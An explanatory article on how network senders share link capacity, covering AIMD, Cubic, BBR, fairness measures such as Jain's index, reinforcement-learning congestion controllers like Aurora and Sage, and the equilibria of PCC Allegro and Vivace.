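# Fair sharing of network capacity among independently trained learning agents

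## How senders share a link without a coordinator

Congestion control is the rule a computer uses to decide how fast to send data over a network it shares with other computers. Nobody allocates capacity on the internet, so each sender sets its own rate from the little it can observe, and the combined effect of these rules determines how capacity is divided. For decades engineers wrote the rules by hand, and most senders ran the same one or a close relative of it. Researchers have since begun to train rules by machine learning, often each one separately from the others it will later share a network with. AI agents (systems built on language models that browse websites and call other software) raise a similar problem when many of them use the same service.

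### Capacity, queues and delay

A *flow* is a stream of data from one sender to one receiver. It travels in packets of up to about 1,500 bytes across a chain of links. A *bottleneck* is a link whose capacity limits the flows that cross it. When packets reach the bottleneck faster than it can carry them, the router in front of it queues them in a buffer. If the buffer is full, the router drops any packets that arrive. The receiver acknowledges the data it gets. The *round-trip time* (RTT) is the time from sending a packet to receiving its acknowledgement, and the *base RTT* is the RTT when all queues are empty.

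A path with a bottleneck of 100 megabits per second (Mbps) and a base RTT of 40 milliseconds has a *bandwidth-delay product* (BDP) of 4 million bits, or 500 kilobytes. The BDP is the amount of data that fills the path without any queueing. A sender's throughput is the data it has in flight, meaning sent but not yet acknowledged, divided by the RTT. With 250 kilobytes in flight, a lone sender gets 50 Mbps and half the link's capacity is unused. With 500 kilobytes, it gets the full 100 Mbps. With 750 kilobytes, it still gets 100 Mbps, because the extra 250 kilobytes wait in the queue and raise the RTT to 60 milliseconds. If the buffer holds one BDP, it is full at 1,000 kilobytes in flight, where the RTT has doubled to 80 milliseconds, and any further data is lost. Chiu and Jain (1989), in *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance*, named the point where throughput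 stops rising the "knee" and the point where loss begins the "cliff". Between the two, a lone sender gains no throughput by putting more data in flight.

When two senders share a link, their packets wait in the same queue. If their base RTTs are equal, they see the same RTT throughout, and once the link is full, each sender's share of the capacity equals its share of the data in flight. On a 100 Mbps link, a flow with 750 kilobytes in flight gets 75 Mbps, and a competitor with 250 kilobytes gets 25 Mbps. Past the knee, a flow can therefore gain throughput by putting more data in flight only if it has a competitor. *Are we heading towards a BBR-dominant Internet?* (Mishra, Tiu and Leong, 2022) bases its whole model of competing protocols on this relation.

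A sender cannot look up the bottleneck's capacity, the number of other flows or their rates. Routers can divide a link by serving each flow in turn (fair queueing), but when they forward packets in order of arrival, a sender has to rely mainly on missing acknowledgements and a growing round-trip time (RTT). Both signals arrive up to a round trip late, and both are ambiguous. A packet can be lost at random on a link with spare capacity, and the RTT rises in the same way whether the sender's own packets or those of other flows fill the queue.

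Ignoring the clues is worse, because senders can then fill a link with data that is dropped further on. *Rate adaptation, Congestion Control and Fairness* (Le Boudec, 2021) gives an example in which two sources share a link of 110 kilobits per second. The first sends 100 kilobits per second, and the second sends 1,000, although a later link on its path carries only 10. The shared link can pass a tenth of what arrives, so 10 kilobits per second get through from the first source and 100 from the second. The later link then drops 90 of those 100, which leaves a total useful throughput of 20. If the second source had sent only 10, neither source would have lost anything and the total would have been 110. On a ring of links where every source behaves like the second one, useful throughput falls towards zero as the sources send faster. The internet went through such a *congestion collapse* in the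 mid-1980s, when TCP, its main protocol for reliable delivery, had no end-to-end congestion control.

### Additive increase, multiplicative decrease

Preventing collapse only requires that senders slow down when the network is overloaded. Reaching equal shares as well is harder because no sender knows the others' rates. Chiu and Jain worked out which linear rules achieve both when the only feedback is a single bit, "overloaded" or "underloaded". A linear rule sets the next rate to a + b × the current rate, with one pair of constants for increases and another for decreases. They settled on *additive increase, multiplicative decrease* (AIMD), which adds a constant to the rate when the network is underloaded and multiplies the rate by a fraction when it is overloaded.

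Suppose two flows on the 100 Mbps link start at 90 and 10 Mbps. Each adds 1 Mbps per round trip, and both halve their rates whenever the total reaches 100.

| Cycle | Rates when the link is full (Mbps) | Rates after halving (Mbps) | Gap after halving (Mbps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 and 10 | 45 and 5 | 40 |
| 2 | 70 and 30 | 35 and 15 | 20 |
| 3 | 60 and 40 | 30 and 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 55 and 45 | 27.5 and 22.5 | 5 |
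| 5 | 52.5 and 47.5 | 26.25 and 23.75 | 2.5 |

When both senders halve their rates, the large flow loses 45 Mbps and the small one loses 5, which cuts the gap between them in half. Each flow then gains 25 Mbps as the senders speed up until the link is full again, so the gap stays the same during the climb. A cycle lasts 25 round trips, or about a second if each takes 40 milliseconds, so the flows are nearly equal after four seconds, even though neither sender has learned anything about the other.

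Other combinations of increase and decrease fail. If both flows subtract a constant instead of halving, the gap of 80 Mbps never changes. In Chiu and Jain's diagram, which plots one flow's rate against the other's, the system then moves back and forth along one diagonal line. If both the increase and the decrease are multiplicative, the ratio stays at nine to one. Chiu and Jain prove that for linear rules of this kind, the decrease has to be multiplicative and the increase has to contain an additive part. The step size is a compromise because larger steps bring the link to its target load sooner but then overshoot it by more.

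New sources get their share by the same mechanism. Le Boudec simulates two AIMD sources on a 10 Mbps link, with initial rates of 3 and 15 Mbps, and a third that starts sending at step 100. The rates still converge, and no source needs to detect that the number of sources has changed.

The proof relies on strong assumptions. All senders get the same signal at the same moment, and all react before the next one arrives. Chiu and Jain say they cannot guarantee convergence when feedback delays differ drastically. The proof also assumes that every sender uses the same constants, which was so natural in 1989 that it is easy to overlook as an assumption.

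### Cubic and BBR

The classic form of AIMD in TCP is Reno, which adds one packet per round trip to its *congestion window* (its limit on data in flight) and halves the window on a loss. This works well on paths that hold few packets, but recovery is too slow on paths that hold many. A path of 10 gigabits per second with an RTT of 100 milliseconds holds about 83,000 packets. After halving a window of that size, a Reno flow needs about 41,500 round trips, or more than an hour, to return to full size.

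Cubic is the usual replacement. According to its current standard, by Xu, Ha and colleagues, in *CUBIC for Fast and Long-Distance Networks*, it is the default in the Linux, Windows and Apple network software. Like Reno it fills the buffer until a packet is lost. It then stores the window size at which the loss happened, W_max, cuts the window to 0.7 of its size, and regrows it according to the time t since the cut:

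W(t) = C × (t − K)³ + W_max

Here C is a constant, 0.4 in Linux, and K is the number of seconds the curve takes to return to W_max. The window grows quickly at first, levels off near the old peak, and speeds up again beyond it if no loss has occurred by then. On the example link with a buffer of one BDP, a lone Cubic flow hits the limit at 1,000 kilobytes in flight, drops to 700, and needs about eight seconds to return, regaining seven-eighths of the difference in the first four. Since 700 kilobytes is still more than the BDP, the queue never empties, and the RTT varies between 56 and 80 milliseconds instead of falling to the 40 milliseconds of an empty queue. Because Cubic's window growth depends on elapsed time rather than the number of round trips, flows with different RTTs end up with similar windows, so a flow with half the RTT gets about twice the throughput. With Reno the ratio can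 reach four to one if both flows lose packets at the same moments. Cubic flows converge more slowly than Reno flows because they cut their windows less after a loss, and the delay is greatest when there are few flows.

BBR, which Google introduced in 2016, estimates the two quantities in its full name, "Bottleneck Bandwidth and Round-trip propagation time", instead of waiting for the buffer to overflow. It measures how fast the network is delivering its data and takes the highest recent value as the available bandwidth. It takes the lowest RTT of the last ten seconds as the base RTT. The product of the two is an estimate of the BDP, which for a lone flow on the example link should be 500 kilobytes. BBR sends at about the estimated bandwidth and caps its data in flight, in the original version at twice the estimated BDP. To keep the bandwidth estimate current, the original version, as Mishra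 and colleagues describe it, sends at 1.25 times the estimated rate for one round trip to check for more capacity, at 0.75 times for the next to drain the resulting queue, and at the estimated rate for six more. Every ten seconds it cuts its data in flight to four packets so that the queue can empty and it can measure the base RTT again.

That last step works only if the other flows let the queue empty. A BBR flow beside a Cubic flow may never measure an RTT below, say, 56 milliseconds when the base RTT is 40. It would then overestimate the base RTT by 40 percent and set its cap on data in flight too high as a result.

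The third version of BBR does more to leave room for competing flows. Cardwell, Swett and Beshay (2026), in the draft specification *BBR Congestion Control*, have it stop probing upwards once losses exceed 2 percent in a round trip, and leave some headroom below the level at which it last met heavy loss. They also time the probes to accommodate Reno and Cubic, which need long stretches without loss to build up a window. On a path of any size, a BBR flow waits two to three seconds or about 62 round trips between probes, whichever is shorter. On the example link, the wait is at most about two and a half seconds. The draft gives finding the bandwidth available to the BBR flow priority over leaving room for Reno and Cubic.

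### What counts as a fair split

When flows share a single link and each can use as much capacity as it gets, the standard definitions of fairness all give equal shares. They give different splits when flows cross different numbers of links. For example, consider a network with three 100 Mbps links in a row. One long flow crosses all three links, and each link also carries one short flow. If the long flow gets x Mbps, each short flow can get 100 − x Mbps.

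*Max-min fairness* protects the smallest rates. An allocation is max-min fair if raising any flow's rate would mean lowering that of another flow whose rate is no higher. Raising all rates together from zero, and freezing the flows on each link as it fills, produces this allocation. Here all three links fill at the same moment, so every flow gets 50 Mbps and total throughput is 200 Mbps.

An allocation is *proportionally fair* if no change to it can make the percentage changes in the flows' rates add up to more than zero. The 50/50 split fails this test because, if 1 Mbps moves from the long flow to the short ones, the long flow loses 2 percent while the three short flows gain 2 percent each. Equivalently, a proportionally fair allocation maximises the sum of the logarithms of the rates, which here is ln x + 3 ln(100 − x), where x is the long flow's rate. Setting the derivative to zero gives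 1/x = 3/(100 − x), so x = 25. The long flow gets 25 Mbps, the short flows get 75 each, and the total rises to 250. If another 1 Mbps moved away from the long flow, it would lose 4 percent and the other three would gain about 1.3 percent each, so the changes would cancel out.

Mo and Walrand (2000), in *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control*, fitted both ideas into one family, known as *α-fairness*. It maximises the sum of x^(1−α)/(1−α) over all flows, with the logarithm taking over at α = 1. The larger α is, the more weight the worst-off flow carries. For the three links the solution is x = 100/(1 + 3^(1/α)):

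| α | Long flow (Mbps) | Each short flow (Mbps) | Total (Mbps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (maximum throughput) | 0 | 100 | 300 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 90 | 280 |
| 1 (proportional) | 25 | 75 | 250 |
| 2 | 37 | 63 | 227 |
| 10 | 47 | 53 | 205 |
| towards infinity (max-min) | 50 | 50 | 200 |

A controller trained to maximise total throughput may shut out the long flow altogether, since that gives the highest total, as the top row shows. The choice between the other rows is not purely technical. The long flow uses three links to deliver what a short flow delivers with one, so each megabit it carries displaces three. Proportional fairness gives the long flow a lower rate for this reason, while max-min fairness makes no such adjustment. A practical advantage of proportional fairness is that senders can reach it without a coordinator. *Fairness and stability of end to end congestion control* describes two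 classes of rate-control algorithm whose equilibrium is proportionally fair.

### Jain's index

Experiments need a number, and the most common one is Jain's index. For n flows with rates x₁ to xₙ it is

J = (x₁ + … + xₙ)² / (n × (x₁² + … + xₙ²))

Equal rates give 1. If one flow has everything, the index is 1/n. For two flows on the 100 Mbps link:

- 50 and 50: 10,000 / (2 × 5,000) = 1
- 67 and 33: 10,000 / (2 × 5,578) ≈ 0.90
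- 90 and 10: 10,000 / (2 × 8,200) ≈ 0.61

The AIMD flows traced above thus go from 0.61 to 0.86, 0.96 and 0.99 in three cycles.

These values make the allocations look fairer than they are. With two flows, the index cannot fall below 0.5 even if one of them gets nothing, so 0.61 is close to the bottom of the scale. A score of 0.90 means that one flow has twice as much as the other. Chiu and Jain note that if k of n flows share equally and the others get nothing, the index is k/n, so with more flows 0.90 can also mean that one flow in ten gets nothing. The proportionally fair allocation on the three links, which many network theorists would call ideal, scores 0.89.

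The index also doesn't show which flow lost bandwidth. A learned controller that takes 90 Mbps from a Cubic flow gets the same score as one that gives up 90 Mbps to it, though the difference matters to anyone deciding whether to deploy the controller. Measures of harm show this difference because they compare a flow's performance beside a competitor with its performance alone. The index doesn't account for unused capacity either, so two flows that get 5 Mbps each on a 100 Mbps link score a perfect 1.

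### When the rule is no longer shared

Go back to the two AIMD flows and change a single constant. Both still add 1 Mbps per round trip, but one of them now cuts its rate to 0.7 on overload while the other keeps halving. They no longer converge to equal rates. Whenever the link fills, the first flow has 62.5 Mbps and the second 37.5, and this repeats in every cycle for as long as the two compete. Neither rule is faulty. Two copies of either one would have split the link evenly. (Cubic, which does cut to 0.7, takes smaller additive steps to compensate where it imitates Reno.)

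Nothing in the network stops a sender from changing its constants or its whole rule. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises these protocols, reviews new ones. *Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms* (Duke and Fairhurst, 2024) explains that the IETF is cautious because a new algorithm could affect flows that use the standard rules. But the review is voluntary, and Xu and colleagues record that operating systems adopted Cubic without it. The IETF made Cubic a standard after years of use at internet scale. Like Cubic, BBR needs changes only at the sender.

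So far there have been few new congestion-control rules, and their designers knew what they would be competing with. They tuned constants such as Cubic's additive step and BBR's probing interval so that older flows could coexist with the new ones. A controller trained by itself on a simulated link has no such tuning unless someone built it into the training. How is capacity divided when many independently learned rules replace the shared one?

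## What a learned controller observes, does and is rewarded for

A learned controller does the same job as Cubic or BBR, but it uses a rule found by a program. The designers choose which measurements the controller receives, which adjustments it can make, how to score the results and which networks to train it on. The program then searches for a rule that scores well.

Most recent designs use *reinforcement learning*, a form of trial and error. The rule is a *policy*, usually a small neural network. The training program runs the policy on a simulated or real network, computes a score (the *reward*) after each action, and shifts the policy towards actions that led to high rewards. Training usually stops before deployment. After that, the policy is a fixed function from measurements to adjustments, and the reward is no longer computed. PCC Vivace is an exception because it keeps testing small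 rate changes while it runs.

### Aurora, one step at a time

Aurora is old by the standards of this field, but simple enough to work through by hand. Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2019), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, divide time into *monitor intervals*, short periods during which the sender keeps its rate fixed. For each interval the sender computes three numbers from the acknowledgements:

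- the latency gradient, which is how fast latency is changing, in seconds per second
- the latency ratio, which is the interval's mean latency divided by the lowest mean of any interval so far
- the sending ratio, which is the number of packets sent divided by the number acknowledged

None of these depends directly on the link's speed or the path's length. Jay and colleagues left out absolute values so that a policy trained on one kind of link would work on others, and this succeeded when a flow had the link to itself. Aurora, trained at 1.2 to 6 Mbps, made nearly full use of links of up to 128 Mbps.

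The policy takes in the numbers from several recent intervals, so that it can react to trends. Jay and colleagues tried histories of one to ten intervals and found that two eventually did about as well as ten. Mbrice and Liu (2026), in *Fair-Aurora*, a course project that rebuilt the controller to study fairness, use ten, which gives 30 inputs. The neural network turns these into a single number a, which in their version lies between −1 and 1. The next rate is then

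- current rate × (1 + 0.025a) if a is zero or positive
- current rate / (1 − 0.025a) if a is negative

The largest possible step therefore multiplies or divides the rate by 1.025. At that step, doubling the rate takes 28 intervals (1.025^28 ≈ 2), or 2.8 seconds if each interval lasts one round trip of 100 milliseconds. Halving takes just as long, whereas Reno halves its window after a single loss.

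The reward for each interval is

10 × throughput − 1000 × latency − 2000 × loss

with throughput in packets per second, latency in seconds and loss as a fraction of the packets sent. An extra packet per second is thus worth 10 milliseconds of latency, or half a percentage point of loss.

Suppose a lone Aurora flow sends 380 packets per second on a link that can carry 400 (4.8 Mbps), with a base RTT of 100 milliseconds and an empty queue. The policy puts out a = 1 three times in a row:

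| Rate (packets per second) | Latency gradient | Latency ratio | Sending ratio | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 380 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3,700 |
| 389.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3,795 |
| 399.2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3,892 |
| 409.2 | 0.023 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 3,899 |

The third increase takes the flow past the link's capacity. In each interval, about one surplus packet joins the queue and adds 2.3 milliseconds of delay. The reward still rises at first, because using the last of the spare capacity raises it more than a millisecond of waiting lowers it. But if the flow stays at 409.2, the queue keeps growing, and by the fourth interval the reward is lower than it would have been at 399.2. A policy trained to maximize only the next interval's reward would overshoot every time, so training has to count later rewards too. When Jay and colleagues counted only the immediate reward, Aurora learned nothing useful. It learned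 fastest when each interval's reward counted for 99 percent as much as the one before.

All this training took place on a simple network. For each run, the simulator picked a capacity of 100 to 500 packets per second, a latency of 50 to 500 milliseconds, a buffer of 2 to 2,981 packets and a random loss rate of up to 5 percent. These values stayed fixed throughout the run. A single sender started at 30 to 150 percent of the link's capacity, and no other flow used the link.

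### Remy, Orca and Sage

Three other designs fill in the same parts differently.

| | Main observations | What it adjusts | What training maximises | Other flows in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Latency trend, latency ratio, sending ratio | Rate, by at most 2.5 percent per interval | Own throughput, less latency and loss | None |
| Remy | Spacing of acknowledgements and of sent packets, RTT ratio | Window and gap between packets | Log throughput less weighted log delay, over all senders | Up to 15 copies of itself |
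| Orca | Includes highest bandwidth and lowest RTT so far | Cubic's window | Own throughput relative to delay | None |
| Sage | 69 statistics on delay, throughput and loss | Window, by a ratio | Own throughput relative to delay, and an equal share beside Cubic | Cubic, in recordings |

Remy is the oldest of the four and has no neural network. Winstein and Balakrishnan's *TCP ex Machina* describes it as a program that searches for a table of rules before any real sender uses them. Each rule covers a range of values of the three observations and sets a multiplier for the window, a number of packets to add to it and a minimum gap between packets. Because a rule can both multiply and add, Remy could in principle arrive at something like AIMD, which Aurora cannot do because its steps are purely multiplicative.

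The search starts with a single rule for all circumstances. The program simulates at least 16 networks for 100 seconds each, finds the rule that the senders used most, tries about 100 variations of it and keeps the best. Every so often it splits the most-used rule into eight, so the rules become most detailed for the conditions senders encounter most often. The general-purpose versions had 162 to 204 rules after a few hours on a large server.

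Remy tests a variation of a rule by giving it to all the senders at once and adding up their scores. With logarithms in the score, this favours equal shares on a single link. Two flows at 50 Mbps together score ln 50 + ln 50 = 7.8 for throughput, while a split of 90 and 10 scores 6.8. A rule that helps one sender by crowding out another therefore loses. The weakness is that the designer has to assume what the network looks like. The general-purpose versions were designed for 1 to 16 senders, all following the same table, on a link of 10 to 20 Mbps with an RTT of 100 to 200 milliseconds. When Winstein and Balakrishnan designed a version for exactly 15 Mbps, it did best at that speed, but its performance fell quickly at higher or lower speeds.

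Orca (2020) adds a learned policy on top of Cubic. According to Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025), in *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, Cubic adjusts the window with every acknowledgement, and the policy corrects it once per monitor interval, after which Cubic continues from the corrected value. Orca's reward is based on *power*, which is throughput divided by delay, and has no term for fairness. Emara, Wang and colleagues note in *Pareto* that Orca relies mainly on Cubic to share fairly.

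Cubic may not be enough to keep Orca's flows fair. Cubic flows approach equal shares only over many cycles of growth and loss, and Orca's learned policy can overwrite the congestion window many times within a single cycle. The policy can also perform poorly outside its training conditions. *A Unified Congestion Control Framework for Diverse Application Preferences and Network Conditions* (Du, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) reports that Orca was trained on links of 6 to 192 Mbps and failed to use all of a link's capacity when it was lowered to 5 Mbps.

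Sage learned from recordings of existing protocols. Yen, Abbasloo and Chao (2023), in *Computers Can Learn from the Heuristic Designs and Master Internet Congestion Control*, ran 13 human-designed protocols from the Linux kernel, including Cubic and the second version of BBR, in more than 1,000 emulated network settings. They recorded over 60 million data points, each containing the state of the network, the ratio of the new window to the old one, and a reward. Training then took a week on one GPU, without sending any packets. The program estimated which recorded actions had led to good results and trained the policy to favour them, even when they came from different protocols.

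Sage has two rewards. In recordings of a lone flow, the reward is a version of power that also penalises loss. Where the flow shared the link with Cubic, the reward is

e^(−8(x − 1)²)

where x is the flow's throughput divided by its fair share. A flow with exactly its fair share gets 1. A flow with half of it gets 0.14, and so does one with one and a half times as much, so the formula penalises giving way as heavily as taking too much. Yen and colleagues could compute x because they controlled the emulated link and knew how many flows were on it. On the internet, the policy has to infer it from its 69 statistics.

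In the recordings, Cubic flows react only to BBR, Vegas and the other recorded protocols, whereas in live training they would react to Sage itself. If Sage combines the recorded protocols' actions in a new way, Cubic may respond in a way that no recording contains. Yen and colleagues kept the policy close to recorded actions, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

### How training alone leads to unfair sharing

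Jay and colleagues themselves warned that Aurora had "a significant probability of behaving unfairly in some scenarios". The reward is the most obvious possible cause. Suppose two Aurora flows share the link that carries 400 packets per second, with 200 each. If one rises to 300 and the other drops to 100, the first gains 1,000 points of reward, enough to offset an extra second of latency or the loss of half its packets. Its reward doesn't account for the other flow's lost throughput.

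But a policy trained alone has had no chance to discover this. A lone sender gains no throughput past the knee, so the policy learns to stop near it. Jay and colleagues point out that a policy trained beside TCP might learn to cause packet loss on purpose, because TCP then backs off and frees capacity. Adding other flows to the training without adding the missing term to the reward could therefore make sharing less fair.

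*MARLIN* shows how easily a designer can end up with that combination. Galliera, Morelli and colleagues (2023) trained a controller on a real network with background traffic and deliberately left fairness for later work. Their reward compares the data delivered so far with what the flow would have delivered by using the full link, so capacity that goes to other flows lowers the reward. Three of the four large background flows sent at fixed rates without congestion control, so the policy had little chance to learn how its behaviour affects flows that respond to congestion.

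A policy like Aurora's is trained on an empty link, where only the sender's own packets can fill the queue. During training, rising latency therefore always means that the sender is going too fast, and slowing down always helps. On a shared link, as Emara and colleagues note, a sender can observe delay even though its rate is below what the link carried earlier. The policy still responds as if only its own packets had filled the queue.

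The outcome depends on the competitor. If Cubic fills a deep buffer and the policy slows down because latency is high, Cubic's window grows into the freed space. Latency therefore stays high, and the policy slows down again. If this repeats often enough, the learned flow is left with very little capacity.

With a shallow buffer, the same policy can err in the other direction. A buffer of 10 packets on a 30 Mbps link adds at most 4 milliseconds of delay, so loss is almost the only sign of congestion. Aurora was trained with random losses of up to 5 percent, which slowing down doesn't prevent, so it learned to keep sending despite them. In a demonstration by Jay and colleagues on such a link, with 1 percent random loss and a single flow, this let Aurora use far more of the capacity than Cubic did. When the two share a link, Cubic slows down after a loss while Aurora keeps sending. Cubic's slowdown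 shortens the queue, and a shorter queue was a sign of spare capacity on the training link.

Differences in arrival time cause another measurement error. Suppose the base RTT is 100 milliseconds and a standing queue adds 30. An Aurora flow that started on the empty link computes a latency ratio of 1.3. A flow that joins now has never measured less than 130 milliseconds, so it computes a ratio of 1.0 and can't detect the queue, which favours the newcomer. In Orca, a similar error can work against the newcomer because the policy also relies on the highest bandwidth it has measured. Mazilu and colleagues found that Orca limited its sending rate when a Cubic flow had already filled the link, since it could observe neither the true base RTT nor the link's capacity.

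Copies of Aurora don't inherently tend towards equal shares either. Two copies that start together measure the same queue, and their observations leave out absolute rates, so a copy with 90 percent of the link gets nearly the same inputs as one with 10 percent. The same inputs produce the same action, which multiplies both rates by the same factor, so the ratio stays at nine to one, as it did for the hand-written rules that both increase and decrease multiplicatively. Only differences in timing or measurement can bring the two rates together.

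Such differences may be enough in practice. In Mbrice and Liu's simulations, two Aurora flows that started at different times averaged a Jain's index of 0.90, equivalent to a two-to-one split. The worst of 50 runs scored 0.67. Mbrice and Liu attribute this result to the random losses in training, which they think trained the policy to cut its rate quickly. That explanation is doubtful, because a sender can't avoid random losses by cutting its rate. The later flow's lower latency ratio may have contributed as much. Either way, nobody designed the outcome, and a different training range could change it.

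### Prototypes and production

Du and colleagues wrote in 2021 that no learning-based controller had moved into production systems, and blamed slow convergence, unfairness, erratic results and the computing power such controllers need. Fuhrer, Shpigelman and colleagues made the same observation in *Implementing Reinforcement Learning Datacenter Congestion Control in NVIDIA NICs* (2022) and dealt with the problem of computing power. A controller in a modern data centre has one or two microseconds to make a decision, but their neural network needed 450 microseconds on a network card. They converted it into a set of decision trees that needed 0.9 microseconds, and ran these on NVIDIA's production network cards in a cluster of 64 computers.

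This is first-hand evidence from the manufacturer that a learned controller can run on commercial hardware, but the test used benchmark traffic, so it doesn't show that any customer relied on the controller. Sage has also run outside the laboratory, in a research experiment where Yen and colleagues sent test traffic between servers in 16 American cities and 13 servers elsewhere in the world.

More recent evidence on deployment is limited. In 2025 Mazilu and colleagues still described the existing learned controllers as ad hoc prototypes. They list 13 that use reinforcement learning, only six of which have public code. Sage came with a prebuilt Linux kernel that wouldn't run directly on their hardware, so they ran it in a virtual machine. They mention no data centre operator, content-delivery network or video service that uses a learned controller for its customers' traffic. But they cover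 published research, and a company can change the software on its own servers without announcing it.

Fuhrer and colleagues also trained NVIDIA's controller, unlike Aurora, with many flows at once, each run by a copy of the same policy. Leaving aside a small allowance for short queues, the reward is highest when a flow's RTT ratio (its RTT divided by the base RTT) times the square root of its rate equals a fixed target. Flows in the same queue have about the same RTT ratio, so they can all hit the target only if their rates are equal. A data centre, unlike the public internet, has a single operator, who can install this policy on every network card. Its flows will then compete mostly with flows run by the same policy.

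## Where selfish learners settle

How copies of Aurora divide a link depends on what the policy learned in training. Performance-oriented Congestion Control (PCC) instead computes a score while sending, and each sender moves to whichever rate scores higher, so it is possible to calculate the rates at which a group of senders will settle. The senders are selfish in the economist's sense, because each one's score covers only its own throughput, losses and delay. They can still share a link equally, but with a badly chosen score they also lose almost half of the data they send.

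### Testing two rates

*PCC* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2015) describes the first version, now known as Allegro. A sender at 100 Mbps tries a slightly higher and a slightly lower rate for one monitor interval each. It uses the acknowledgements to compute a score for each rate, called the *utility*, and moves towards the rate with the higher score. An earlier draft, *PCC* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2014), gives the details. The first test compares 101 with 99 Mbps. The sender runs the comparison twice, in random order, and moves only if the same rate wins both times. Otherwise it stays at 100 and tests rates further apart, up to 5 percent either way. Once it has chosen a direction, it takes larger and larger steps until the utility falls.

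This method compares the results of a higher and a lower sending rate, so the sender doesn't have to guess why a packet was lost. If the losses are random, the higher rate gives more throughput with about the same loss rate, so the sender speeds up. If the sender itself is overloading the link, the higher rate causes more loss and adds hardly any throughput, so the sender slows down.

### Equal shares and 44 percent loss

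The simplest utility that Dong and colleagues considered is throughput minus lost packets. Let x be one sender's rate, S the total rate of all n senders, C the capacity and L the fraction of packets lost. The link drops whatever it can't carry, so L = 1 − C/S when S exceeds C, and every sender loses the same fraction. One sender's utility is then

x(1 − L) − xL = x(1 − 2L) = x(2C/S − 1)

At its best rate, a sender gains nothing from a small change. Raising x also raises S by the same amount, so the condition is

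2C/S − 1 − 2Cx/S² = 0, or x = S − S²/(2C)

The right-hand side is the same for every sender, so all the rates must be equal. Setting x = S/n gives a total of

S = 2C(n − 1)/n

This is a *Nash equilibrium*, a state in which no participant gains by changing only its own behaviour. On a 100 Mbps link it looks like this:

| Senders | Total sent (Mbps) | Loss | Each receives (Mbps) |
|---|---|---|---|
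| 2 | 100 | 0% | 50 |
| 3 | 133 | 25% | 33 |
| 10 | 180 | 44% | 10 |
| 100 | 198 | 49.5% | 1 |

Jain's index is a perfect 1 in every row. As the number of senders grows, the loss tends to 50 percent.

The senders overshoot because each one's utility leaves out the losses it causes the others. When ten senders each send 10 Mbps, they just fill the link and each has a utility of 10. If one goes up to 11 Mbps, the link drops about 1 percent of all packets. That sender's utility rises to 10.78, while the other nine fall to 9.80 each. Together the nine lose 1.78, more than twice what the first one gains. All ten have the same incentive to send more, and they stop only when each sends 18 Mbps to receive 10, which leaves each with a utility of 2.

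### Allegro's cut-off

Allegro fixes this by making throughput nearly worthless once losses pass 5 percent. Its utility is

x(1 − L) × σ(L − 0.05) − xL, where σ(y) = 1/(1 + e^(ky))

The function σ is a *sigmoid*, a smooth step from 1 down to 0, and k sets its steepness. With k = 100, the sender's throughput counts almost fully when there is no loss, 73 percent at 4 percent loss, half at 5 percent and less than 1 percent at 10 percent. With this formula, the calculation above gives a loss of about 2.5 percent for ten senders, instead of 44 percent. With more senders, the loss approaches 5 percent, where the total rate is 20/19 of the capacity.

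Dong and colleagues state two theorems about this utility. According to the first, if k is at least 100 and at least 2.2(n − 1), exactly one set of rates is stable, and all the rates in it are equal. The second concerns a simplified sender that raises its rate by a fraction ε if that would score better than lowering it by ε, and lowers it otherwise. If all senders do this, every rate ends up between (1 − ε)² and (1 + ε)² times the equilibrium rate, which is within about 2 percent of equilibrium when ε is 1 percent.

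The second theorem may be surprising because Allegro's steps are multiplicative in both directions. Two senders following hand-written rules of that kind would stay at nine to one forever, but PCC senders on the same link can move in opposite directions. For example, suppose flows of 90 and 10 Mbps fill a 100 Mbps link, with k = 100. The large flow scores 87.8 at 90.9 Mbps and 88.5 at 89.1 Mbps, so it slows down. The small flow scores 10.0 at 10.1 Mbps and 9.8 at 9.9 Mbps, so it speeds up. When the large flow tests a higher rate, it adds nine times as much overload as the small flow does, and the extra loss applies to nine times as many packets. Aurora's observations do not include this difference.

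The condition on k is awkward in practice because a sender doesn't know how many others share its link. With 47 or more senders, 2.2(n − 1) exceeds 100, so the theorem no longer covers a fixed k of 100, though that value may still work.

### Vivace and the price of tolerating loss

Dong, Meng and colleagues (2018), in *PCC Vivace*, replaced both the utility and the way a sender chooses its steps. Vivace's utility is

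x^t − b × x × (latency gradient) − c × x × L

The latency gradient is the same measurement that Aurora uses. Absolute latency would mislead a sender that slows from twice the link's capacity to slightly less than that, because the queue keeps growing and latency rises even though slowing down was right. The exponent t is below 1, so each extra megabit per second is worth less than the one before. The defaults are t = 0.9, b = 900 and c = 11.35, with rates in Mbps.

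Allegro uses only which of two rates scores better, while Vivace also uses the size of the difference. Vivace tests rates 5 percent above and below the current one, calculates the slope of the utility between them and changes its rate in proportion. A lone sender at 50 Mbps on an otherwise idle 100 Mbps link measures a slope of about 0.6, so it first raises its rate by 0.6 Mbps. Without the latency term, the same sender at 110 Mbps with a full buffer measures a slope of about −10.8. It would cut its rate by 10.8 Mbps, but Vivace at first limits a change to 5 percent of the rate, or 5.5 Mbps. Vivace's slow increases and fast decreases follow from the utility, whereas Reno's designers wrote them in by hand.

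Vivace's main fairness theorem is that any number of senders with this utility converge to equal rates when they share one bottleneck that forwards packets in order of arrival. Another theorem is that, for n senders on a link of capacity C, the RTT at equilibrium is the base RTT if b is at least t × n^(2−t) × C^(t−1). The default b of 900 meets this condition for up to 1,000 senders on a 1,000 Mbps link.

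The coefficient c determines how much random loss a sender puts up with before slowing down. The default corresponds to 5 percent at 100 Mbps. Tolerance of this kind is useful on a poor wireless link, but the sender then tolerates losses from congestion as well. Dong and colleagues give a simplified case with t = 1 and no latency term. To tolerate a random loss rate of p, c must be 1/p, and n such senders settle at a loss of

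L = (pn − 1)/(n − 1)

or at no loss if n is 1/p or less. For p = 5 percent, up to 20 senders share the link without loss. With 40 senders the loss is 2.6 percent, with 100 it is 4 percent, and as n grows it approaches p itself. A perfectly good link thus ends up nearly as lossy as the worst link that its senders were set to tolerate.

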